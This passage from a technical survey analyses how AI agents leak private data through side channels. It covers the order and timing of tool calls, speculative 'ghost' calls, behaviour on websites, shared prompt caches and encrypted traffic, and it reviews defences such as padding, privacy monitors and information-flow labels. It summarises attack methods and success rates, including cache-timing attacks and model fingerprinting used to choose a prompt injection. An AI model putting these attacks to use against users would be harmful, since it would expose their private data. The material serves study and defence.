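|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$ | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| $s = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The numbers are illustrative but realistic for delays like these. Normally distributed jitter would produce them if the gap between the two requests had a standard deviation of about half a second.

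A check that considers only which orders are possible finds the same two orders for each secret, so the assistant passes. Neither order rules out an appointment. Yet an observer who starts with equal odds can guess $s = 0$ when search comes first and $s = 1$ when maps comes first. The chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.98) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.97) = 0.975.$$

The observer is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The order is informative even when the odds are unequal. If only 5% of users have a clinic appointment, a maps request that arrives first raises the probability of an appointment from 5% to about 72%.

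### Why a truly concurrent model also accepts the race

Without times, the assistant is

$$(q_s.r_s + \text{read}.q_s.r_s) \mid q_m.r_m.$$

The search task is the steady assistant from the earlier examples, which sends the same request whether or not it reads the email. SBNDC and distributed non-interference (DNI) both compare the system before and after *read*, with any further reading prevented. The system is $q_s.r_s \mid q_m.r_m$ both before and after, so no equivalence can separate the two.

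Recording overlap and causal order therefore doesn't help. The two requests are independent whether or not the assistant has read the email, and either can come first. Reading the email only delays the search request by about two seconds, which an untimed model can't represent.

The analyst can repair the model by adding either time or probability. If each event carries a timestamp, an observer with a clock can distinguish the typical runs. If the observer sees only the order, the analyst can replace the open choice between orders with the probabilities in the table. Both repairs need information about how long the tasks take. Mantel and Sabelfeld (2002), in *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*, note that security definitions based on traces, including their own, commonly leave out probabilities.

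### Probabilistic non-interference

Programmers faced this problem with threads long before agents existed. In *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, Volpano and Smith (1999) started from their own type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check. It guaranteed that secrets could not change which final values of the low variables were possible, assuming a scheduler that chooses the next thread completely unpredictably. A real scheduler is more regular, so they considered one that flips a fair coin at every step.

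Their example has a secret bit $x$ and a public variable $y$:

- Thread A tests $x$, performs two idle steps if $x = 1$, and then sets $y$ to 1.
- Thread B performs one idle step and then sets $y$ to 0.

The final value of $y$ shows which thread finished last. When $x = 0$, each thread needs two steps, so $y$ ends as 1 with probability 1/2. When $x = 1$, thread A needs four steps and finishes first only if thread B gets at most one of the first five coin flips, which happens in 6 of 32 cases. So $y$ ends as 1 with probability $26/32 = 13/16$. Both values of $y$ are possible for either secret, but their probabilities depend on the secret.

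Volpano and Smith therefore required the joint probability distribution of the final low values to be independent of the initial high values. For the assistant, let $O$ be everything the observer sees in a run, including order and times where they are visible. Probabilistic non-interference requires that

$$\Pr[O \in E \mid s = 0] = \Pr[O \in E \mid s = 1]$$

for every set $E$ of possible observations. If an untrusted tool can choose its replies, the equation must hold for every way of choosing them.

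Volpano and Smith prove that a program meets the requirement by treating the program as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. They use a probabilistic version of unwinding, comparing two runs that start with different secrets and showing that, after each step, both runs have the same probability of being in each group of states that look alike to Low.

### Allowing a small difference

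Exact equality is a severe test. A difference of one in a billion violates it, although no observer could make much use of it. A common relaxation sets a maximum distance $\delta$ between the two distributions:

$$\max_E \bigl|\Pr[O \in E \mid s = 0] - \Pr[O \in E \mid s = 1]\bigr| \le \delta.$$

The left side is the total variation distance. If this distance is $d$, the best guess of an observer with equal prior odds is right with probability $(1 + d)/2$. In the mailbox race, the distance is $0.98 - 0.03 = 0.95$, which gives the 97.5% above. In Volpano and Smith's example, it is 5/16, so an observer of $y$ can guess $x$ correctly about 66% of the time.

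A limit on $\delta$ for one run gives little protection unless the number of runs is also limited. Suppose one order occurs 55% of the time with one secret and 45% with the other. The distance is 0.1, and a guess from a single observation is right 55% of the time. If the assistant plans 101 trips while the secret stays the same, and the runs are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. The distance for $n$ independent runs is at most $n$ times the distance for one, so a designer who wants a total of at most 0.1 over 100 runs can guarantee it with a $\delta$ of 0.001 per run.

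The definition covers the model's random choices as well as the scheduler's. Suppose the model puts search first with probability 0.6 when the prompt contains no clinic email and 0.4 when it does, so the distance is 0.2. If the scheduler then swaps the two requests in 10% of runs, whatever the secret is, the distance falls to 0.16. If the secret also affects the delays, the difference they cause may add to the difference caused by the model's choices. In *Formalizing Probabilistic Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow used the proof assistant Isabelle to formalise a language in which both the scheduler and the individual threads can behave randomly.

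Turning off random sampling can make a leak worse. If the model in this example always chose the more likely order, it would put search first without the email and maps first with it, and the distance would rise from 0.2 to 1.

### Systems with both chance and open choices

Some choices, such as which reply a malicious tool sends, have no known probability. The calculus in *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* therefore has some states where the system or its environment chooses an action and others where the system moves at random with stated probabilities. The paper restates BSNNI, BNDC and SBNDC using equivalences that also compare these probabilities.

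In this notation, $[p]P \oplus [1-p]Q$ behaves like $P$ with probability $p$ and like $Q$ otherwise. The mailbox race becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&\tau.([0.98]\,\text{search}.\text{maps}.0 \oplus [0.02]\,\text{maps}.\text{search}.0)\\
{}+{}\; &\text{read}.([0.03]\,\text{search}.\text{maps}.0 \oplus [0.97]\,\text{maps}.\text{search}.0).
\end{aligned}$$

The assistant fails even the probabilistic form of BSNNI, the weakest of the three properties, because the probabilities after *read* are different. If the analyst removes the probabilities, the two halves are identical and the assistant passes SBNDC. The paper proves that any system that passes a probabilistic check also passes the corresponding ordinary one. The converse fails because a 50–50 choice and an 80–20 choice between the same actions look the same without their probabilities.

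The paper's own example is a lottery run by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. Two people hold one ticket each, and the contract seeds its random draw with a block's timestamp. A ticket holder who creates the block can manipulate the timestamp and raise their chance of winning from 1/2 to almost 1. Manipulating the timestamp is the high action, and the draw and its result are low. Like the mailbox race, the lottery passes every non-probabilistic check and fails the probabilistic ones.

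These checks require equal probabilities, so they would reject even a change from 0.50 to 0.51. They also don't model durations, which the paper leaves to future work. Someone has to calculate or measure the probabilities, here 0.98 and 0.03, before the check can begin.

Stochastic process models do include durations. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (Romanello, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compares six equivalences for such models. One intended use is checking non-interference. In these models, each activity has a rate $r$ and finishes within time $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-rt}$, so its average duration is $1/r$. When two activities race, each finishes first with a probability proportional to its rate.

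For the mailbox assistant, this kind of model would understate the leak. Search takes one second on average if $s = 0$ and three if $s = 1$, while maps averages two. In the model, search therefore comes first with probability 2/3 if $s = 0$ and 2/5 if $s = 1$. The observer would guess $s$ correctly only 63% of the time instead of 97.5%, because the modeled delays vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to their average. An analyst can represent a steadier delay as a chain of many short activities, but this adds states to the model.

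### Removing races inside the system

Volpano and Smith's remedy is a command called *protect*, which runs a block of code as a single step while all other threads wait. If thread A protects its test of $x$ and the idle steps that follow, it takes two steps for either secret value, and $y$ ends as 1 with probability 1/2 in both cases. Their theorem requires this protection for every conditional or counted loop whose condition contains a secret. Protected code can't contain loops that might run forever, because a thread stuck in one would block all the others.

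The theorem also relies on a type system that bans secrets from the conditions of open-ended loops anywhere in the program. Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* describes such restrictions as severe and offers a system that allows secrets in these conditions as long as no later command in the same thread changes a public variable. The corresponding rule for an agent is that a task must not make a visible call after it has spent an amount of time that depends on a secret.

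Strong security, the property that Mantel and Sabelfeld study, takes timing into account and holds under any scheduler. They prove that if every thread is secure in this sense, so is a distributed system in which the threads' programs exchange messages, so each part can be checked separately. But few ordinary programs are secure in this sense. Zdancewic and Myers point out that type systems that treat running time as visible usually reject even a program that waits for a secret-dependent time and then sets a public variable to a constant.

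Their own alternative is observational determinism, which John McLean and Bill Roscoe had proposed earlier. Write $m \approx_L m'$ if two starting states look alike to Low, and $m \Downarrow T$ if $m$ can produce the trace $T$. The requirement is

$$m \approx_L m' \;\wedge\; m \Downarrow T \;\wedge\; m' \Downarrow T' \;\Rightarrow\; T \approx_L T'.$$

Every run from one state must look to Low like every run from the other. The scheduler may still make choices, but none of them may change what Low sees. Like lazy security, this requirement avoids the refinement problem. It also implies probabilistic non-interference, and because only one observation is possible, nobody needs to know the probabilities. *Probabilistic Noninterference Based on Program Dependence Graphs* (Giffhorn and Snelting, 2012) uses the requirement in an algorithm that checks concurrent programs for probabilistic non-interference.

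Zdancewic and Myers enforce the property by combining a type system with a ban on races. If two threads access the same memory location and at least one writes to it, the program must fix the order of those accesses. The ban also rejects some programs that never touch a secret, such as two threads that write different constants to one public variable. They defend this strictness by pointing out that another program's memory accesses could depend on a secret and, through their effect on the processor's cache, delay one of the writes and so affect which comes last.

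However, their ban on races applies to each memory location separately. It therefore allows a program to write to two locations in parallel, although an observer might see which write came first. Terauchi showed in 2008 that this order can reveal a secret, and proposed a stricter definition. The search and map services correspond to two locations, so protecting a secret from a company that runs both requires the stricter definition.

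Deian Stefan and colleagues took a different approach in a 2012 system for the programming language Haskell. A thread that needs secret data hands the work to a separate thread and carries on. If it waits for the result, its own label rises and it can no longer send anything to a low observer. Even a secret computation that never finishes therefore can't delay a public thread, which closes both the termination channel and the internal timing channel. Threads can still affect each other's speed if they share a processor or, in an agent, a limit on how many requests the model provider accepts per minute.

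### Hiding delays from an observer with a clock

Fixing the order of two requests doesn't hide their timing. The usual way to hide it is padding, which adds delay until the fast case takes as long as the slow one. A programmer can pad the two branches of a conditional, but Zdancewic and Myers note that this is awkward with loops, recursive functions and cache effects. Holding the result until a fixed time is simpler. This works if the result is always ready by then, so the designer needs to know the longest it can take.

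Predictive mitigation, which Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers introduced in 2010, does not require a known worst case. A component between the program and the outside world predicts a schedule and releases one message at each scheduled time. As long as messages are ready on time, their timing reveals nothing. If a message is late, the component switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the interval, and the observer learns only that the prediction failed at that point.

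Doubling keeps the number of failures small. In a run of $T$ time units there can be about $\log_2(T+1)$ of them, and each happens at one of at most $T+1$ times. The total leak is therefore at most about

$$\bigl(\log_2(T+1)\bigr)^2 \text{ bits}.$$

For a run of 1,023 seconds with one-second units, this is 100 bits. That is a strong guarantee for a long encryption key in constant use, because the leak grows much more slowly than the running time, but it doesn't protect the clinic appointment, which is a single bit. If the first scheduled release is at two seconds, the search request is ready in time when $s = 0$ and late when $s = 1$, so whether the first prediction fails reveals the secret.

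### A type system for distributed protocols

Type systems can check a protocol with several participants before it runs. Bertoni, Giallorenzo and Peressotti (2026), in *Type-Based Enforcement of Non-Interference for Choreographic Programming*, apply one to choreographies. A choreography is a single program that describes the whole protocol, and a compiler derives each participant's program from it.

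Every variable has a security label. When the protocol branches on a secret, the type checker raises a second label to record that the current step depends on it. Until the branch ends, no participant may store or receive a value in a low variable. The check rejects an assistant that branches on the mailbox to send different queries to a low variable at the search company, or to send the same two requests in a different order.

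The theorem applies to two runs that both finish, and it covers only the final values of the low variables. The mailbox race satisfies it because the search and map companies end up with the same requests in either order. The guarantee does not cover timing, termination, message sizes or scheduler-dependent behaviour. It also does not cover a network observer, because the type system assumes private channels. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that a later version could add timing to the model, and they leave declassification to future work.

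Their main example is a password-reset service that must not reveal whether an email address belongs to an account. The insecure version replies either "email sent" or "unknown user". The secure version always replies "check your inbox", but contacts the mail system first if the account exists. If that step takes noticeable time, someone who times the reply can still tell whether the account exists.

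Like the workflow language of Bollig and colleagues, the type system permits a leak through control messages, which only tell another participant which branch to follow. A participant can send one after branching on a secret, because the rules place no security condition on these messages and the messages don't affect the final variables.

### Defences for an agent runtime

Agents are slow compared with ordinary programs. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reports that seconds to minutes pass between an agent reading shared data and taking its next action, because a language model has to generate text in between. Freezing every other task for that long, as *protect* would, is rarely practical. Khan measured a milder restriction, locking data that several agents share, and found that it raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with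 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Khan aims to keep shared data consistent, but one of the remedies could also help keep data secret. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the effects of parallel tool calls can happen in a different order from the one intended. A sequencer prevents this by making them follow a fixed order. It would also stop the mailbox race from revealing $s$ through order, provided that the harness fixed the order before the model read the mailbox. Otherwise, the sequencer would preserve an order that the model had chosen because of the email.

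The table compares some rules for the harness, ignoring jitter and assuming that the wording of the requests is always the same.

| Rule | Requests when $s = 0$ | Requests when $s = 1$ | Does order reveal $s$? | Do times reveal $s$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search at 1 s, maps at 2 s | Maps at 2 s, search at 3 s | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed order | Search at 1 s, maps at 2 s | Search at 3 s, maps just after | No | Yes |
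| Fixed release times | Maps at 2 s, search at 5 s | Maps at 2 s, search at 5 s | No | No |
| Separate task for the email | Search at 1 s, maps at 2 s | Search at 1 s, maps at 2 s | No | No |

A separate task is the best choice here because it hides the secret without slowing the assistant down. The harness chooses the visible requests from the user's instructions alone and sends them without waiting for the mailbox. The separate task reads the email, combines it with the replies and shows the result only to the user. This works however much the model's speed varies, but the harness should also give the two tasks separate request limits.

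This arrangement doesn't work when a request has to use something from the mailbox. The user might agree to reveal the town of the appointment, but not how long or complicated the clinic's email is. The request then has to follow the private work, and its timing needs padding to hide how long that work took.

Padding adds long waits when delays vary by seconds. Suppose a model usually takes 5 seconds to write a request and takes less than 20 seconds in 99% of cases. Releasing every request at 20 seconds adds 15 seconds to a typical one, so ten requests in sequence would take two and a half minutes longer. The remaining 1% would still be late, and if the secret can affect which requests those are, each request can increase the distance $\delta$ by as much as 0.01, and ten can increase it by as much as 0.1. The delays could be acceptable for an overnight research task, but probably not for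 someone waiting for a hotel recommendation.

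## What outside services learn from speculative calls and response times

Even if a harness fixes the order and timing of the requests an assistant needs, private data can still leak through requests the assistant doesn't need. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much an agent reveals through abandoned speculative calls, which they call ghost tool calls.

### Issued and committed traces

Suppose a user asks an agent about the penalty for ending a lease early. While the model is still planning, the harness searches for tenants' rights, searches for nearby apartments and asks a loan company for its current rates. The agent answers from the search on tenants' rights and discards the other results. The search company can now guess that the user wants to move, and the loan company can guess that someone needs money, although the user mentioned neither.

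The issued trace $S$ contains every call the harness sent. The committed trace $C$ contains only the calls whose results the agent used. If $O_i$ stands for what observer $i$ records, the observer's extra exposure is

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C).$$

Here $O_i(C)$ is what the observer would have recorded if the harness had never speculated. In the lease example, the extra exposure is the apartment search and the loan request. Deleting the ghost calls from the real log does not always produce $O_i(C)$, because those calls may have delayed later requests or filled a cache. Speculative calls that the agent uses can also add to the exposure, but only for an observer who records order or time and so sees them arrive early.

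Cancelling a speculative call later can't reduce this exposure. A harness can undo a speculative change to a file it controls, but it can't erase the call from another company's logs. Limiting speculation to read-only tools doesn't help either, because even a search that changes nothing sends the query to the service.

### How much ghost calls reveal

Mohammadi and colleagues gave each test task a sensitive label, such as a particular health, legal or employment problem. Claude Opus 4.7, playing the adversary, saw what the tool providers would have recorded and had to pick the label from a list. There were three main tests, each with three random seeds (repetitions with different random choices):

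- **Fixed plans:** the researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand and fixed the calls that the agent would finally use.
- **Live planner:** a language model planned the same 30 tasks itself.
- **Replay:** the researchers recorded a live planner's speculative calls for 150 tasks and replayed them under twelve policies, so that only the policy differed.

The table shows how often the adversary found the right label under seven of the policies.

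| Policy | Fixed plans | Live planner | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |
| Unrestricted speculation | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Access list of permitted tools | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Read-only tools | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Scrubbing the record later | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Rewriting sensitive arguments | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Local substitutes for outside tools | 42% | 0% | 0% |
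| Guessing at random | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

With fixed plans, speculation more than doubled the adversary's success. Access lists, read-only limits and later scrubbing made no difference, because none of them changes a permitted search before it is sent. The text of the calls revealed the most. In a smaller test on nine tasks, the adversary found all nine labels from arguments and tool names, five from destinations and tool names, and three from tool names alone.

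Speculation made much less difference in the other two tests. For the live planner, the confidence intervals with and without speculation overlap. In the replay, the difference was 2.4 percentage points and borderline significant (p = 0.052). Fixed plans help isolate what ghost calls add, but the live planner's results are probably a better guide to what a working agent would reveal.

With the live planner, the figures for rewriting and local substitutes are far below the figure for no speculation, so these policies must also have hidden information in calls that the agent needed. The prototype keeps using a local substitute's answer even if the agent later commits to the call. In another run of the 150 tasks, the substitute policy sent no requests to providers, which explains why the providers learned nothing.

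The study found no clear loss of usefulness. On 30 tasks, a model judge gave answers an average score of 0.83 without speculation, 0.78 with unrestricted speculation, and 0.79 with either rewriting or substitutes, and all the confidence intervals overlap. But the tools in this test were simulated. A travel assistant would lose more usefulness, because no local substitute can provide tonight's hotel prices.

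Speculation also saved little time, cutting the median wait by 5.4% with one search tool and by 12.3% when each task triggered at least three speculative calls in parallel. For an agent that handles private data, turning speculation off may be the simplest solution.

### Privacy contracts

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a way to keep speculation while limiting what it reveals. Under their Speculative Tool Privacy Contracts, a monitor checks each call before it leaves. The monitor allows the call, rewrites it, sends it to a local substitute, defers it until the agent commits, or blocks it, depending on the sensitivity of the arguments, the destination, and how likely the agent is to need the result. If a label is missing, the monitor defers or blocks the call.

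A soundness theorem guarantees that information with a forbidden label never enters an observer's extra exposure. It relies on three assumptions:

1. Every call passes through the monitor first, and no outside log, cache or retry queue receives the raw text before the monitor decides.
2. The labels are correct.
3. Rewritten calls and local substitutes don't release the forbidden information.

The prototype does not satisfy the assumption about labels. On 394 calls, its rule-based labeller agreed with Claude Opus 4.7 on the sensitivity of the arguments only 31% of the time. It gave every argument the most sensitive label without reading it, which errs on the side of caution, but it also labelled as public some destinations whose addresses contained a user's pseudonym. The policies tolerated some labelling errors. When the researchers relabelled about 20% of the sensitive items as public, a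 weaker adversary found the right label 5.8% of the time with rewriting, compared with 11.6% under unrestricted speculation.

The threat model also treats the company that runs the language model as trusted. If the model is remote, this company receives the user's data before the monitor examines any call.

### Extra exposure and non-interference

The definition of extra exposure compares two versions of the agent with the same secret, one that speculates and one that doesn't. Non-interference compares the same agent with two different secrets. If $S_x$ is the issued trace when the secret is $x$, and $C_x$ is the committed trace, the two comparisons are

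$$O_i(S_x) \text{ with } O_i(C_x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad O_i(S_x) \text{ with } O_i(S_y).$$

The travel assistant shows that they can give different answers. As before, $s = 1$ means that the mailbox mentions a clinic appointment.

| What the assistant does | Extra exposure? | Does the observer learn $s$? |
|---|---|---|
| Never speculates, but searches near the clinic if $s = 1$ | No | Yes |
| Always requests a weather forecast and discards it | Yes | No |
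| Requests a route to the clinic if $s = 1$ and discards it | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no extra exposure can therefore still be insecure. In the test with fixed plans, the adversary found 44% of the labels even without speculation, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance.

Extra exposure also counts only what the observer gains, not what goes missing. Suppose the monitor blocks a request that the assistant needs whenever its argument is sensitive. Nothing enters $\Delta_i$, but the missing request can reveal the secret, as it did with the cancelling assistant. The soundness theorem therefore doesn't imply non-interference. A stronger condition would be that $O_i(S_x) = O_i(C_x)$ for every secret. Speculation would then be harmless if the agent was already secure without it, because

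$$O_i(S_x) = O_i(C_x) = O_i(C_y) = O_i(S_y).$$

But this condition would rule out the harmless weather forecast. A more practical rule is to choose speculative calls from the user's instructions alone, as with the visible requests in the previous section. For example, if the assistant always requests both train and bus times, the provider can't tell which of them the private calendar made necessary.

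The adversary's success rate is closer to a test of non-interference, because the labels vary between tasks. If the calls revealed nothing about the label, the adversary could do no better than chance. However, the user's request also varies between tasks, so the test doesn't separate what the user meant to reveal from what the agent revealed in addition. A direct test of the travel assistant would keep the request fixed and change only the mailbox.

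The success rates are also lower bounds on what the calls reveal, because a better adversary might find more. When Mohammadi and colleagues pooled the results for all twelve policies on 30 tasks, Opus found 33% of the labels, while a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples found 65%.

### Who can observe timing and traffic

Other researchers have measured leaks to observers who rely partly or wholly on behaviour, response times or encrypted traffic. An untrusted tool can have the same access as some of these observers but not others.

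| Observer | What the observer can see | Can an untrusted tool's operator be in this position? |
|---|---|---|
| A website or tool that the agent uses | The agent's requests, clicks and pauses on that service | Yes, always |
| Another customer of the model provider | How fast the provider answers the customer's own prompts | Yes, by opening an account |
| A network operator | The size, timing and usually the destination of encrypted packets | Only if the operator also has access to the network |

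### What websites learn from an agent's behaviour

Shopping sites record clicks and scrolling as well as searches. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents disclose through these actions in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, covering 180 tasks, two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models. Each prompt mixed facts the task required with private facts it didn't. For example, an agent shopping for glucose test strips might also know that the user was recently divorced. It could reveal the divorce by clicking on a category of divorce party supplies, without typing anything about it.

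The agents disclosed irrelevant private facts about five times as often through behaviour as through text. A filter on outgoing text would therefore miss most of these disclosures. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agents started raised task success by up to 17.9%, so privacy and usefulness did not conflict here.

The counts depend on a language model that had access to the private facts when it judged each action. It evaluated one run at a time, so its judgments couldn't establish whether the agent would have clicked on the same item without information about the divorce.

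A website can also identify the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models doing research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A classifier given only the models' actions and the timing between them identified the most distinctive model with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 96%. For the hardest model to identify on the hardest set of tasks, the score was 45%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The classifier worked poorly when the same models ran in a different harness, unless its training data included both harnesses.

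The model's identity isn't private user data, but it could help a malicious site choose a prompt injection that works on that model. The study also tested random delays as a defence. The delays weakened the original classifier, but it largely recovered after training on delayed recordings, relying more on the actions themselves. Random delays are therefore a poor substitute for the fixed release times described in the previous section.

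### Shared caches

Language model providers cache the work they have done on a prompt. If a new prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses that work and starts its answer sooner. Agents benefit greatly because each prompt in an agent's loop begins with the previous one. But if customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast answer that another has recently sent the same text.

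In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that began with text another account had just sent with times for new random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers alerted them.

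This audit is close to a test of probabilistic non-interference, with the other account's prompt as the high input and the response time as the low output. Without caching, the response times would have the same distribution whatever the other account's prompt was. The researchers reported a leak only if the difference was significant at the $10^{-8}$ level, so false alarms are very unlikely, but they may have missed weaker leaks.

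Later work measured how much text such a leak can reveal. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks on 500 samples and three models. One attack uses delays to identify the next token of a secret text among 467 candidates. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so caching saves more time. Another attack uses the order in which the server answers a batch of requests, because the server prioritizes prompts it has partly cached. It succeeded 68% to 82% of the time, which shows that hiding delays isn't enough if the order still depends on the secret.

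These tests ran on a server that handled one request at a time, which makes the signal unusually clear. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) used a working server with other users and measured the chance that a randomly chosen cached request looks faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, where 50% means no signal. This chance fell from 65% under ordinary traffic to 53% when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, then rose to 57% at full overlap. Heavy traffic makes each measurement less reliable, but an attacker can repeat measurements, and Abu Bakar doesn't regard such traffic as a defence.

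A provider can remove the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, much as the partitioned disk gave each user a separate block. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) does this by tying cache entries to the customer's identity. Customers then can't reuse each other's work on text they have in common. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches increased the median wait for the first token by 44% to 46% on the largest model. An agent's wait would probably increase less, because it mostly reuses its own earlier prompts.

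Yan and Zhang's own defence keeps the shared cache but delays suspicious responses until they look uncached. It reduced the success of all three attacks to at most 0.4% and added no more than 1.5% to the median wait for public prompts. A sensitive prompt took about 418 milliseconds instead of 150, but only while someone was probing it. Their theoretical guarantee is a bound on the distance between the timing distributions of cached and uncached responses, like the $\delta$ in the previous section.

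The default setting lets one guess through before the delays begin. One guess could be enough to reveal the clinic appointment, which is a single bit, though a long secret takes many guesses to recover. But to make that guess, an attacker would have to know everything in the prompt before the secret, because the cache matches text only from the beginning. For an agent, this includes its standing instructions and whatever it has already read.

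### Encrypted traffic

Earlier research on chatbots showed that encrypted traffic can still reveal what a conversation contains. Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of encrypted tokens to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *Whisper Leak* (2025) classified the topics of prompts from the sizes and timing of packets. For many of the 28 models tested, its attack could identify 5% to 20% of conversations on a sensitive topic without any false alarms, according to Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures, but none of the three defences in *Whisper Leak* gave complete protection.

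Speculation inside the language model can also leak information about the user's prompt. In speculative decoding, the server drafts several tokens ahead and keeps the correct ones. The pattern of correct and incorrect drafts affects the packets it sends. In a study that Schneier on Security summarises, an observer could pick the user's prompt out of 50 more than 75% of the time when the model's choices were only slightly random. With more randomness, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% by chance.

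An observer of agent traffic can also profile the user. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866. It used the mix of agents to guess the person's occupation from 12 broad groups. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users and for 69.1% of 49 real participants, based on the participants' stated preferences. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) also found signs of users' browsing styles in the encrypted traffic of agents visiting ten websites.

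An observer may be able to identify a group of agents' task from only part of the group's traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, an observer trained on the ten types of task being tested saw only the traffic between one agent and its model. It identified the group's task 66.5% to 78% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With the whole group's traffic, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from the training examples. Tasks would probably be even harder to identify in real traffic, which would include unfamiliar ones.

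The sites a web-browsing agent visits can reveal more than the timing of its visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents that visited 70 to 140 domains for each question. Another language model tried to reconstruct the question from the list of domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the question's purpose and 0.735 for matching the type of source the user needed. The main test used only 20 questions. Adding the visit times did not consistently improve the results. Over a simulated week of browsing, an observer could also infer up to 19 of a user's 32 personal traits.

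Mohammadi and colleagues found that a network observer could recover only 4% of the labels, close to the 3.3% expected by chance. The server names in their tests seldom depended on the topic, whereas Jeong's agents chose different websites for each question. An agent can therefore hide more from the network by using the same few services for every task.

Visiting fewer sites helps for the same reason. When Jeong and colleagues limited the trace to a tenth of the domains, the score for matching the purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61, and the quality of the agent's reports barely changed. Running one decoy question alongside the real one also reduced the score to 0.61, but the agent then had to research both questions.

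## Agent runtimes that track information flow, and what they prove

Using fewer services reveals less to the network, but an agent can still put the clinic's address in a search query. Several recent agent runtimes try to prevent this by labeling data with how secret or how trustworthy it is and passing those labels on to everything computed from the data. Labels can keep private text from an untrusted tool even if the model paraphrases it. They are less effective against leaks through decisions, order and timing, which most of the runtimes' proofs don't cover.

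### How labels spread through an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind FIDES, an agent system they built at Microsoft. Labels on data are ordered by how restrictive they are, and $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ means that $\ell_2$ is at least as restrictive as $\ell_1$. Two labels combine into their join, $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the only levels are low and high, joining them gives high. A more detailed label lists who may read the data. Joining two of these keeps only the readers on both lists, because something derived from two documents may reveal the contents of either.

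The runtime follows four rules:

1. Data receives a label when a tool reads it. An email's label, for example, might list its sender and recipients.
2. A tool's result inherits the labels of the request, its arguments and everything the tool may have read.
3. The model's context takes the join of the labels of everything in the prompt, and whatever the model writes inherits that label.
4. Before a call leaves, the runtime compares the labels of its arguments with what the tool's operator may see. If a label is too restrictive, the runtime blocks the call.

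For the second rule, let $\ell_f$ be the label of a call to tool $f$, let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be the labels of its arguments, and let $\tau(x)$ be the label of each stored item $x$ in the set $R(f)$ that the tool may read. Then

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x).$$

Any stored item that the tool may have changed gets the same label, so an agent can't remove a private note's label by saving the note and reading it back.

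Here is how the rules apply to the travel assistant when only the user and the clinic may read the clinic's email:

| Step | Who may read the new data | Who may read the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a travel plan | Anyone | Anyone |
| The assistant searches for hotels and gets a reply | Anyone | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the clinic's email | User and clinic | User and clinic |
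| The assistant tries to ask maps for a route from the station to the centre | User and clinic | The runtime blocks the call |

The runtime blocks the maps request even though its text has nothing to do with the email. Because labels don't depend on a request's wording, they catch paraphrases and encodings that a filter for the word "clinic" would miss. But once an assistant has read the mailbox, it can no longer write a request to any untrusted tool.

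Integrity labels work the same way. A reply from an untrusted tool makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy can then forbid payments from that context.

Labels can leak information if they depend on the secret. Suppose the runtime labels newsletters as public and clinic emails as private. The assistant can still call the maps tool after finding only newsletters, but not after finding a clinic email, so a missing request reveals the appointment. Giving the whole mailbox one label, whatever it contains, avoids this leak.

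### Branches and assignments that never run

Copying a secret into a message is an explicit flow. An implicit flow reveals the secret through a decision, such as searching only if there is a clinic email. Like the type checker for choreographies, a monitor can catch implicit flows by raising an extra label when the program branches on a secret. Everything the program does inside the branch inherits that label.

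This isn't enough, because a branch can also convey information by not running. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give an example that goes back to Fenton's work in the 1970s. For the travel assistant, the program would be:

1. Set *send* and *tmp* to true.
2. If $s = 1$, set *tmp* to false.
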